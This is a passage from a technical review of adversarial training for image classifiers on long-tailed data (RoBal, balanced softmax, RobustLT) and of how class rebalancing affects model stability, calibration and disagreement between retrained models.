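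The two effects can oppose each other. In the example, adversarial training raises the error under attack from 0.27 to 0.35 if each class counts equally. When Cho and colleagues trained real networks on long-tailed CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robust accuracy over all classes at the imbalance ratios they tried. Only the rarest class behaved as the theorem predicts, with more of its images classified correctly under attack after ordinary training than after adversarial training. That experiment used an ε of 2/255, a quarter of the standard size.

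### Ten trucks out of a thousand

Researchers make a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 by deleting training images until the class sizes fall steadily from 5,000 to, for example, 100. That imbalance ratio of 50 leaves about 14,000 images, of which 0.7% are trucks, the rarest class. The test set stays balanced, with 1,000 images per class.

Cho and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on this dataset with plain adversarial training. Under PGD attack, it correctly classified 29.3% of all test images but only 1.0% of the 1,000 trucks.

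Even before any attack, the network recognised only 12.7% of trucks, compared with 52.7% of all images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* that the drop was largest for the rarest classes.

They separate the two kinds of failure with the equation

robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error,

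where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right until someone attacks them. The boundary error is 11.7 points for trucks and 23.4 for all images, which makes trucks look safer. But the network recognised few trucks to begin with. Only about 8% of the trucks it recognised survived the attack, compared with 56% of all the images it recognised.

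### Wu and colleagues: robust accuracy that wasn't there

Wu and colleagues described their 2021 study as the first to examine adversarial robustness on long-tailed data. They combined adversarial training with many existing methods for long-tailed data and tested the resulting models against PGD and AutoAttack. One method divided each class's last-layer weights by a power of the number of training examples in that class. Compared with plain adversarial training, this raised accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1% but left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged at 28.2%.

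The gain under PGD came from a weakness in the attack. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the network's decisions stay the same, but the probability of the highest-scoring class becomes almost exactly 1. For a correctly classified image, the loss and its gradient are then practically zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

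Dividing the logits by 100 also weakens PGD. The probabilities become nearly equal, so the attack pushes the image towards an average of the other classes instead of towards the other class it most resembles. The direction also stays the same at every step, so 20 steps do little more than one. AutoAttack gives the same result whatever the scale of the logits.

Correcting for class frequency during training raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 28.2% to 30.6%. Most of the newly correct images must have been close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them back across it.

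Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines a frequency correction with a cosine classifier, a final layer that compares only the directions of an image's features and a class's weights. It ignores their lengths because rare classes tend to have shorter weights, which would otherwise put those classes at a disadvantage.

### Yue and colleagues: one component and a learning rate

Three years later, Yue and colleagues tested RoBal's components by adding them one at a time to plain adversarial training, using ResNet-18 and long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50.

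| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 54.9% | 28.1% | 26.8% | 21 |
| With balanced softmax | 70.2% | 31.9% | 29.5% | 21 |
| With balanced softmax and cosine classifier | 72.0% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Full RoBal | 70.3% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 39 |

Balanced softmax is the frequency correction. During training, it replaces the usual probability of class y with

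n_y e^(z_y) / Σ n_i e^(z_i),

where z_i is the logit of class i and n_i is its number of training examples. This gives common classes an advantage that matches their frequency, so the network doesn't have to build the advantage into its logits. When it classifies new images, it uses the logits alone. The correction is the same as the one for prior shift, except that it takes place during training.

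Under AutoAttack, balanced softmax alone matched the full RoBal method in about half the training time. The cosine classifier raised accuracy by almost 3 points under PGD but lowered it by 1 point under AutoAttack, so it would look like an improvement if tested only with PGD.

In the two-feature example, balanced softmax would move the boundary back to zero and cut the rare class's error under attack from 0.67 to 0.24. This correction would be enough if the shift in the boundary were the only problem.

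Yue and colleagues found a second problem, called *robust overfitting*. As training continues, a network's accuracy on attacked test images begins to fall, even though the training is meant to make the network robust. This is well known on balanced CIFAR-10. Its absence from RoBal's results was odd, because a smaller training set should make it worse.

RoBal's code lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, much faster than its paper described. In the paper, the rate dropped by a factor of ten after epochs 60 and 70. In the code, it dropped by a factor of ten after every epoch from the 60th, and later by a factor of a hundred, reaching about 10⁻²⁶ by epoch 80, so the network practically stopped learning before it could overfit. When Yue and colleagues used the published schedule, accuracy on attacked test images declined steadily after epoch 60.

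Their remedy was data augmentation, such as random rotations, shifts and brightness changes. Earlier studies on balanced data had found that augmentation reduces robust overfitting but doesn't by itself raise the best robust accuracy. On the long-tailed data, it reduced overfitting and also raised the best robust accuracy. One scheme, RandAugment, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2% at the best point in training, and from 27.0% to 33.4% at the end.

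RandAugment seems to improve robustness because its transformations add variety. Of its 14 transformations, only the change in contrast helped when used alone, but robustness rose as the scheme drew on more of them. Three transformations that did harm on their own still improved the result when Yue and colleagues added them to the other eleven. This suggests that the training images lacked variety, which correcting for class frequency cannot supply.

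### Cho and colleagues: a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues also proposed a two-stage defence. They first build a balanced training set by repeating images from rare classes and discarding images from common ones. At an imbalance ratio of 50, this gives 2,500 images per class, with each truck image appearing 25 times. They adversarially train a teacher network on this set for 30 epochs. They then train a second network on the original long-tailed data, using balanced softmax and an extra loss term that pulls this network's outputs on attacked images towards the teacher's outputs on the unaltered versions.

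The teacher is a poor classifier overall. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, its accuracy under PGD was 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for balanced softmax on the full data. But on the ten rarest classes, the teacher scored 14.1% and balanced softmax 12.4%. The second network was more accurate than both, at 22.4% overall and 17.9% on the rarest classes.

The next table gives results for long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50. The "best" columns are for the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) with the highest accuracy under PGD, and the "last" columns are for the network at the end of training.

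| Method | All images, PGD, best | All images, PGD, last | All images, AutoAttack, best | All images, AutoAttack, last | Trucks, PGD, best | Trucks, PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 29.3% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| RoBal | 35.3% | 28.0% | 28.8% | 25.0% | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Balanced softmax | 35.9% | 29.4% | 32.3% | 27.5% | 22.0% | 8.7% |
| Cho and colleagues | 38.9% | 37.8% | 34.3% | 33.7% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

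Robust overfitting was much worse for trucks than for the average image. Between the best and last checkpoints, the accuracy of the network with balanced softmax under PGD fell by 6.5 points over all images and 13.3 points on trucks. The class frequencies were the same throughout training, so the boundary shift in the theorem cannot explain the loss. More likely, the network kept fitting the specific 100 trucks it was trained on.

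The choice of checkpoint also changes the size of the improvement. The abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points on the rarest class, trucks, from RoBal's 15.9% to 36.2% at the end of training. At the best checkpoints, the gain is 3.8 points. With 1,000 trucks in the test set, test-set noise gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the difference has one of about 2 if the scores are treated as separate samples. So the large gain is real for someone who trains to the end, but much of it would disappear if the RoBal user stopped earlier.

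How well the new method prevented overfitting also depended on the network. With WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, the method's accuracy on attacked images of trucks fell from 33.7% at the best checkpoint to 12.7% at the last.

Gains were smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. At the best checkpoints, RoBal beat plain adversarial training by 6.0 points under PGD and 1.3 under AutoAttack, while the new method beat it by 9.6 and 6.8 points, respectively. Cho and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for trucks. RoBal's 33.1% on trucks is probably inflated because its cosine classifier weakens PGD, so the new method's real lead over RoBal there may be larger than 3.8 points.

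The new method's advantage over balanced softmax is smaller than it looks, because the balanced softmax version in the table has no data augmentation. In Yue and colleagues' tests under AutoAttack, the same network with balanced softmax and RandAugment scored 34.2% at its best checkpoint and 33.4% at its last, almost the same as the new method's 34.3% and 33.7%. When Cho and colleagues used RandAugment with both methods on CIFAR-100, their method led by 0.7 points under AutoAttack and by 0.4 points on the rarest classes under PGD.

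No method did well when the rare classes had very few images. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the rarest class in CIFAR-100 has 10 training images. The new method correctly classified 5.2% of attacked images from the ten rarest classes, compared with 4.2% for balanced softmax. Those classes have 1,000 test images in total, so the difference could easily be noise.

### Larger perturbations for rarer classes

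In RobustLT (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues let the attack used in training make larger changes to images from rare classes and smaller changes to images from common ones. Training against larger changes to images of a rare class, such as trucks, pushes the decision boundary away from that class, which counters the shift that imbalance causes.

If K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, the permitted change for class y is

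ε_y = (1 − α)ε + αε × √(log K_y) / [ average of √(log K) over the training images ].

The average permitted change over the training set remains ε, and α controls how much the limit varies between classes. With the published setting of α = 0.3 and an imbalance ratio of 50, the limit is 5.6/255 for the largest class and about 12.9/255 for trucks.

RobustLT also increases the size of the permitted changes gradually. Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound on the final robust error that grows when the attacked images change a lot from one training step to the next. The images change most early in training, while the network is still learning quickly. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, RobustLT therefore raises the permitted changes from zero to their full size over the first 80% of training. In adversarial training on balanced CIFAR-10, the warm-up usually takes no more than 20%.

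The formula comes from a theorem about a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes. The theorem gives the pairs of perturbation sizes that put the boundary halfway between the classes. In the two-feature example with an imbalance ratio of 2, one such pair is 0.1 for the common class and about 0.66 for the rare one. At a ratio of 5, no pair works because the size for the common class would have to be negative.

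Zhang and colleagues present suitable perturbation sizes as always available, but they exist only if the classes are far enough apart for the degree of imbalance. Balanced softmax has no such limit in this example. Zhang and colleagues do acknowledge that the square-root formula depends on their simplified assumptions, and that the general lesson is only that rarer classes should get larger perturbations.

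RobustLT was added to six existing methods. The table shows its effect on balanced softmax with data augmentation, on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Each score is the accuracy under PGD attack on the eight rarest of the ten classes, with the standard deviation over three random draws of the training set.

| Network | Imbalance ratio | Without RobustLT | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 39.9 ± 0.3% | 44.4 ± 0.6% |
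| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 | 28.6 ± 0.9% | 36.0 ± 0.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 | 26.4 ± 0.4% | 32.3 ± 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 33.0 ± 0.2% | 34.1 ± 0.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 31.5 ± 0.3% | 32.5 ± 0.6% |
| DeiT-S | 50 | 28.0 ± 0.9% | 28.7 ± 0.3% |

The gains on WideResNet-28-10 are far larger than the variation between draws. With only three draws, the gains on ResNet-18 and DeiT-S could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method suits large networks.

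Another possibility is that RobustLT mainly prevents overfitting. Without it, the large WideResNet did worse on the rare classes than the small ResNet-18, although the two used different augmentation schemes. The WideResNet's accuracy on all images under AutoAttack was 34.6% without RobustLT and 37.5% with it. Yue and colleagues reported 37.2% at the best checkpoint and 35.1% at the last for the same method without RobustLT on a similar network, so early stopping might achieve much of the same gain. Comparing the best and last checkpoints with and without RobustLT would test this.

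Using different perturbation sizes also helps rare classes less than balanced softmax does. At an imbalance ratio of 100, Zhang and colleagues used them to raise the accuracy of plain adversarial training on the rarer classes from 10.9% to 13.7%, about half the 26.4% reached by balanced softmax with augmentation. Combining all three methods at this ratio lowered clean accuracy on those classes by 1.7 points.

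"Rare" is also broader here than in the truck results, since the eight rarest classes at a ratio of 50 include one with about 2,100 training images. The six methods don't include Cho and colleagues' balanced teacher, so these results don't show which defence is better for a class with 100 images.

Two other methods from 2026 pay more attention to where each class lies relative to the others. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) penalises attacked training images whose internal features drift too far from those typical of their class, and encourages the network to spread the classes evenly. The newest method, *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026), attacks the network periodically during training and records which classes the network confuses,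 and in which direction. It then gives more weight to the vulnerable classes and widens the margin at the boundaries where most errors occur. Both papers report consistent gains on the standard long-tailed datasets.

### Trucks, cats and real attackers

The evidence comes from a narrow set of conditions. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and researchers made the rare classes by deleting images from ordinary ones. A rare disease might have unreliable labels and unusual subtypes that only experts would recognise, problems that trucks in CIFAR-10 do not have.

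Deleting images from a class reduces both its share of the dataset and its number of examples. But Wu and colleagues examined the two effects separately and concluded that removing the network's bias towards common classes was crucial for protecting rare ones. The robust overfitting in later experiments suggests that the number of examples matters too.

The same class is also always the rarest, which in CIFAR-10 is trucks. Classes differ in difficulty even when they are equally frequent. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the least robust class was cats, which had about 1,360 training images, more than thirteen times as many as trucks. Repeating the experiments with cats as the rarest class would show how much the truck results depend on trucks being relatively easy to recognise.

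Few of the comparisons include repeated runs. Cho and colleagues trained their method five times on CIFAR-100 but reported no repeated runs of the competing methods. Their method's accuracy on the rarest classes under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, or about one image in 1,000. This is surprisingly small, because if 20 of 1,000 images each had an even chance of being classified correctly, they alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Differences between papers are much larger. For plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 50, the best checkpoint scored 27.6% under AutoAttack in Cho and colleagues' tests and 25.8% in Yue and colleagues'. That 1.8-point gap is larger than RoBal's gain over plain adversarial training in Cho and colleagues' table.

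Finally, the networks faced the same kind of attack in training and testing, a small change to every pixel. Real attackers have other constraints. A malware author, for example, can add any amount of unused code to an app but cannot remove an instruction the malware needs.

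## Whether rebalancing makes a model steadier

Rebalancing, the usual remedy for imbalance, gives the rare class more influence in training than its frequency alone would. Several of the experiments above used it to raise accuracy on rare classes or groups. But a model that becomes more accurate on rare cases can still give different answers after retraining.

### How rebalancing works

Suppose again that the training set has 9,900 healthy people and 100 sick ones.

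- Random oversampling duplicates rare examples. To balance this training set, each sick person has to appear 99 times.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new rare examples. It picks a rare example xᵢ and one of its nearest rare neighbours xⱼ, and places the new example at xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.
- Random undersampling discards common examples, here all but 100 of the healthy people.
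- Reweighting keeps the data as they are and multiplies the loss on each rare example, here by 99.
- Threshold moving leaves training alone and changes the decision rule. For example, the hospital could flag everyone with a predicted risk above 0.01 instead of 0.5.

Guéneau and colleagues show that reweighting the loss has much the same effect as duplicating every rare example equally often. In their simulation with logistic regression, reweighting raised the intercept and hardly changed the direction of the boundary, so moving the threshold would have given almost the same decisions. This similarity between reweighting and moving the threshold depends on the model fitting the data well. If a straight boundary has to approximate a curved one, the weights also affect where the approximation is good, which can change how the model ranks patients.

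### Influence is not information

The argument that rebalancing steadies a model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The rare class has little influence on training, because the average loss counts each class by its frequency.
2. Rebalancing restores that influence.
3. Therefore the model's performance on the rare class becomes reliable.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. After rebalancing, the model still learns about the disease from the same 100 patients, and a different 100 would have produced a different model.

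The effective sample size puts a number on this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If every example varies equally, the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as steady as the weighted average. With a weight of 1 for each healthy person and 99 for each sick one, the weights add up to 19,800 and their squares to 990,000, so the effective sample size is 19,800²/990,000 = 396. The halfway boundary in the retraining example also gives the two classes equal influence, and its variance is exactly s²/396. With 100 sick people and equal influence for each class, the effective sample size cannot exceed 400, however many healthy people are added.

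| Weight on each sick person | Sick people's share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 5,970 |
| 30 | 23% | 1,666 |
| 99 | 50% | 396 |

The unweighted average in the first row is steady mainly for healthy people, so that row isn't better than the last. Reweighting makes errors on sick people count more in training, but it also makes the average noisier. Intermediate weights add less noise.

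Oversampling can hide this drawback. After duplication, the training set has 19,800 rows, and software that treats them as different patients will report standard errors about seven times too small. Duplicating before splitting the data is worse, because copies of the same patient can end up in both the training set and the test set.

SMOTE places each new example on a line between two patients already in the data, so it has no basis for creating examples of a subtype that is missing from the training set. It can help when the region between two rare cases belongs to the rare class, but it can mislead the model when that region is full of healthy people. Guéneau and colleagues prove that adding examples in chosen places, unlike uniform duplication, can change the ranking. In their experiments on artificial data, adding Gaussian noise to examples near the boundary worked better than methods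 like SMOTE. The gain depends on a correct assumption about what nearby cases look like.

### The last batches again

The method of rebalancing also affects how sensitive the model is to the seed. In the earlier example, the last ten batches might contain 7 rare examples in one run and 19 in another. Without weights, the rare class has 0.5% of the influence on those final steps in the first run and 1.5% in the second. A weight of 99 raises those shares to 35% and 60%, so the same chance difference in ordering moves the boundary much more.

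Filling half of every batch with rare examples keeps the number in each batch constant, although which of the 100 patients appear in the last batches still varies. Ganesh and colleagues found that the last batches largely determined fairness, which suggests that the choice of rebalancing method could matter, but they didn't compare the two methods.

### Averaging many undersampled models

Undersampling to 100 healthy and 100 sick people throws away 9,800 healthy ones, and a different random choice of whom to keep gives a different model. Undersampling raises the standard deviation of the halfway boundary's position from 0.050s to 0.071s.

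Wallace, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Class Imbalance, Redux*, advocate training many models, each on its own balanced bootstrap sample, and combining their predictions, which is a form of bagging. *Reading Notes*, a 2017 summary of the paper, quotes its finding that on artificial data this method predicted better than the alternatives and had lower variance than undersampling alone.

The boundary example shows the source and limit of that reduction. Suppose we train each model on all 100 sick people and a random 100 of the healthy ones.

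| Undersampled models averaged | Standard deviation of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071s |
| 10 | 0.053s |
| 100 | 0.051s |
| No limit | 0.050s |

Half of the variance of a single undersampled model comes from the healthy people it happened to keep. Averaging many such models removes nearly all of that half, because together they are trained on almost everyone. The other half comes from the 100 sick people, who are in every model's training data, so their peculiarities don't average out. Even with unlimited models, the boundary is only as steady as it would have been without undersampling.

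Resampling the sick people too, as Wallace and colleagues do, adds no new patients. It can still help with decision trees, which may change abruptly when a single example is added or removed, because an average over trees trained on bootstrap copies changes more gradually. The limit in the table therefore applies exactly only to learners as simple as this one. Even so, averaging cannot reveal a subtype that none of the 100 patients had.

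### Cavus and Biecek's near-equal models

The most direct evidence on rebalancing and disagreement comes from two experiments. The first, *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024), used 20 datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.5 to 130. Cavus and Biecek balanced each training set by random oversampling, SMOTE, random undersampling and Near Miss, which keeps only the common examples closest to the rare ones. They left the test sets at their original proportions.

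For each version of the training set, a program called forester trained and tuned a range of tree-based models. Cavus and Biecek took the best one as a reference and kept every model whose loss was within 0.05 of it. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Two measures describe how much its members disagree:

- discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any model in the set disagrees with the reference;
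- obscurity is the share of models that disagree with the reference about a case, averaged over all cases.

Suppose four models disagree with the reference on 10, 20, 30 and 100 of 1,000 people. The discrepancy is 0.10, which comes entirely from the fourth model, and the obscurity is 0.04.

Balancing raised both measures, and the increase was clearer for obscurity. Partial balancing did not differ significantly from full balancing, but even the mildest version reduced the imbalance ratio to 1.25, which is almost full balance for a dataset that started at 130. The experiment therefore does not show whether stopping at a ratio of 10 or 20 would have done less harm.

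*Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) reports the second experiment, which tested ten balancing methods on 21 datasets. All ten led to significantly more disagreement than the original data did. The size of the increase is unclear because the paper gives conflicting values for ANSMOTE, a variant of SMOTE. The conclusion says that ANSMOTE raised average discrepancy from 0.4 to 0.6 and obscurity from 0.1 to 0.2, but an earlier passage puts ANSMOTE's values at about 0.4 and just over 0.1. The experiment isn't an independent replication of the first, since it used the same program and included all 20 of the first experiment's datasets.

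Part of the increase probably has nothing to do with the quality of the models. Take the two normal distributions from the retraining example, with averages 2s apart and 1% of people sick. Minimising total errors puts the boundary so far into the rare class that the model finds only 10% of sick people and flags 0.05% of healthy ones. Giving the classes equal influence moves the boundary to the middle, where the model finds 84% of the sick but flags 16% of the healthy. Many more people now have scores close to the boundary. If retraining moves either boundary by the same 0.057s, the share of people who get a different decision is:

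| | Boundary that minimises errors | Halfway boundary |
|---|---|---|
| All people | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| Sick people | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Sick people, relative to the share detected | 10% | 1.6% |

Rebalancing raises overall disagreement seventyfold, and moving the threshold alone would have the same effect. The original model looks steady largely because, like the always-negative rule, it rarely predicts a positive. The rebalanced model is steadier relative to the number of patients it finds.

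The published values fit this explanation. Two models that disagree on 60% of cases must have error rates that add up to at least 60%, which on a heavily skewed test set means many false alarms. Cavus and Biecek measure performance by ROC area, which ignores the threshold, so models with similar areas can flag very different shares of people. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that it flags the same share of people, and report disagreement separately for each class.

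The Rashomon sets also consist of different models trained on the same data, so the experiments measure predictive multiplicity, not the effect of redrawing the sample. They support the claim that rebalancing doesn't remove arbitrary decisions, but they don't show that it makes the learning itself less stable.

Overlap between the classes may matter more than the choice of balancing method. Across the datasets in the second experiment, obscurity had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 with three measures of how badly a straight boundary separates the classes.

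### A risk of 1% that reads as 50%

Rebalancing has a clearer drawback when people use the predicted risk itself. If only 1% of people are sick, a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people multiplies the odds of being sick by 99. It then predicts a risk of 17% for someone whose true risk is 0.2%, 50% for someone at 1%, and 84% for someone at 5%.

Rebalancing makes the predictions look less steady. If retraining moves a person's log-odds by up to 0.5 in either direction, a predicted risk of 1% can become anything from 0.6% to 1.6%. If rebalancing has raised that prediction to 50%, the same movement can put it anywhere from 38% to 62%.

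Clinical researchers have warned that correcting class imbalance can harm calibration. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) argues this using an illustration and simulations with logistic regression. Cavus and Biecek cite it, together with a 2024 simulation study of machine-learning models by Carriero and colleagues, as evidence that balancing changes calibration. The literature review in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* reports that common corrections for logistic regression did not improve the area under the ROC curve and made the models systematically overestimate risk. For some other algorithms, resampling seemed to improve the ranking of patients, but it often produced models that predicted too many events. *Addressing Class Imbalance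 in Low Birth Weight Prediction* adds that moving the threshold can sometimes improve classification by a similar amount without harming calibration.

The hospital can undo much of the error by applying the correction for prior shift, which here means dividing the odds by 99. This works for reweighting, duplication and random undersampling because they change only the class proportions. SMOTE and Near Miss also change which cases represent each class, so no single factor will correct every patient's risk.

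### Class weights and card fraud

In one fraud detection example, weighting seemed to improve the model but also make it less steady. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* tests several methods on real card transactions, of which about 0.25% are fraudulent. Giving frauds more weight in a logistic regression improved average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) on validation data but also increased its variance. At 100 times the normal weight, average precision was 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

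This is weak evidence that class weights make a model unsteady. The wide spread didn't reappear on the test data, where the same setting scored 0.055 with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The standard deviations also come from only a few periods of transactions, and they mix changes in the model with test-set noise.

Other models in the handbook point the other way.

| Model | Rebalancing | Average precision on test data |
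|---|---|---|
| Bagged trees | None | 0.072 ± 0.03 |
| Bagged trees | Undersampled to 50 legitimate per fraud | 0.086 ± 0.022 |
| Bagged trees | Undersampled to equal numbers | 0.069 ± 0.012 |
| XGBoost | None | 0.095 ± 0.030 |
| XGBoost | Frauds weighted 5 times | 0.097 ± 0.025 |
| XGBoost | Frauds weighted 100 times | 0.089 ± 0.030 |

Light undersampling raised the bagged trees' average precision and apparently made them steadier. Balancing the classes fully gave the smallest spread but lost all of that gain. The Fraud Detection Handbook attributes the benefit mostly to more variety among the trees, which reduces overfitting when the trees vote. That would explain why a single decision tree gained nothing. Its average precision was highest without class weights, at 0.068, and the best SMOTE setting reached only 0.056.

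The effect of rebalancing also depends on the measure used. For single trees, stronger rebalancing tended to raise the ROC area but lower average precision. A team that looked only at the ROC area would consider full balance a success, even though it would give investigators a worse list of suspicious payments.

### Balancing groups instead of classes

The strongest argument for rebalancing applies to groups. A model may rely on a cue, such as the background in Waterbirds, that fails in a small group. Giving that group more influence on training can push the model towards a better cue. A smaller gap in error between groups also limits the harm from mixture shift. In the earlier example, an influx of patients over eighty raised the average error by 9.25 points. If group balancing changed the two groups' error rates from 3% and 40% to 6% and 15%, the same influx would raise the average by only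 2.25 points.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, describe resampling by group as a simple and effective baseline, citing Idrissi and colleagues (2022). They also asked whether equal shares are the best target. Using a theoretical model with four groups, formed by two labels and one misleading attribute, they calculated the average of the four group accuracies for 49³ training mixtures. Equal shares gave 0.921. A tenth of all the mixtures scored above 0.918, including some far from balanced, so accuracy is nearly flat over a wide range of mixtures. In experiments with 343 mixtures on each of four image or text datasets, many unequal mixtures also did about as well as equal shares.

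They therefore propose changing the mixture in whichever direction the theory predicts will raise accuracy fastest. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images, they compared this target with equal shares:

| Training data | Average of group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 0.376 |
| Oversampled to equal shares | 0.768 | 0.366 |
| Oversampled to the calculated target | 0.821 | 0.541 |
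| Undersampled to equal shares | 0.777 | 0.837 |
| Undersampled to the calculated target | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The fourth row contains an error, because the average of four accuracies can't be lower than the smallest of them. The last row is consistent and still shows undersampling doing far better than oversampling on this dataset.

Discarding data could beat duplicating it, possibly because a network able to fit every training image has no training errors left for the duplicates' extra weight to act on. *Reading Notes* quotes Wallace and colleagues making the same point, that if the classes are separable in the training data, changing the relative penalties for errors will not reduce the bias towards the common class.

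If a learner puts its boundary halfway between the closest opposing examples, duplicating the rare examples doesn't move the boundary, because the closest examples stay where they were. But the number of distinct examples in each class does affect it. Among 9,900 values from a normal distribution, the most extreme one typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the average, compared with 2.5 among 100 values. The common class therefore extends further towards the rare one, and the boundary ends up about 0.67 standard deviations too close to the rare class. Discarding all but 100 common examples puts it back in the middle on average.

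Undersampling improves accuracy in the worst group here, but it also makes the boundary vary slightly more between training samples, raising its standard deviation from about 0.26s to 0.30s. A method can therefore improve worst-group accuracy without making the model steadier.

Balancing groups also makes training rely heavily on the few examples in the smallest group. In the original Waterbirds training set, undersampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Weighting the groups equally keeps every image but gives an effective sample size of about 650. Either way, the network trains on only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Both methods also need group labels, so they don't protect a subtype that nobody has recognised.

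### What each remedy leaves untouched

| Remedy | Sensitivity it can reduce | Sensitivity it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, oversampling or SMOTE by class | To the seed, if every batch has a fixed number of rare examples | To a new sample of rare cases, and to changes in class frequency |
| Averaging undersampled models | To the seed, and to which common cases each model kept | To a new sample of rare cases, and to changes in class frequency |
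| Balancing labelled groups | To changes in the mix of those groups | To a new sample of the smallest group, and to unlabelled subtypes |
| Moving the threshold | To changes in class frequency, if the new frequency is known | To a new sample, a new seed and changes in the mix |
| Collecting more rare cases | To a new sample | To changes in class frequency |
| Constraining the model more | To a new sample and a new seed | To changes in the mix, which can do more harm than before |
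| Averaging over seeds | To the seed | To a new sample and any change of population |

Collecting more rare cases is the only remedy in the table that adds information about the rare class. Halving the standard deviation of the halfway boundary, from 0.050s to 0.025s, would take about 410 sick people instead of 100. A hospital can seek them out without adding healthy people in proportion, as long as it corrects the predicted risks afterwards. The new patients should resemble those the model will be used on, because adding 300 severe cases from a specialist clinic would make the boundary steadier but put it in the wrong place.

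When no more cases are available, a simpler or more heavily penalised model responds less to the existing ones, as logistic regression did in Miller and Blume's simulation. Shrinking an estimate by a fifth cuts its variance by 36%, but it also moves the estimate away from the data. This hurts predictions for exceptions most, as it did in Waterbirds under a strong penalty.

Cavus and Biecek's second paper recommends removing uninformative variables to reduce disagreement, but its own tests don't support the advice. The tests showed no significant difference in obscurity (p = 0.78) or discrepancy (p = 0.88) between filtered and unfiltered data. A further test that accounted for the balancing method did show a difference in obscurity, which the paper describes as an increase.

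Averaging the predictions of ten models trained with different random seeds takes ten times the computing and cuts the variance due to randomness in training to about a tenth, provided the runs are independent. All ten models still learn from the same rare cases, so the average can look very steady and still change when the hospital retrains the models on next year's patients.

Threshold moving takes the least work of the remedies because it needs no retraining, and it leaves the predicted risks unchanged. It also combines well with averaging. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (Collell, Prelec and Patil, 2016) proposes applying it to a bagged ensemble as an alternative to training on rebalanced data. But a hospital that chooses its threshold from only 40 known patients can't be sure what recall it will get.

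Correcting for class frequency helps more against adversarial attacks than against a new sample, because part of the vulnerability to attack comes from the position of the decision boundary. For example, balanced softmax made networks more robust to attack without any new images, though it didn't prevent robust overfitting.
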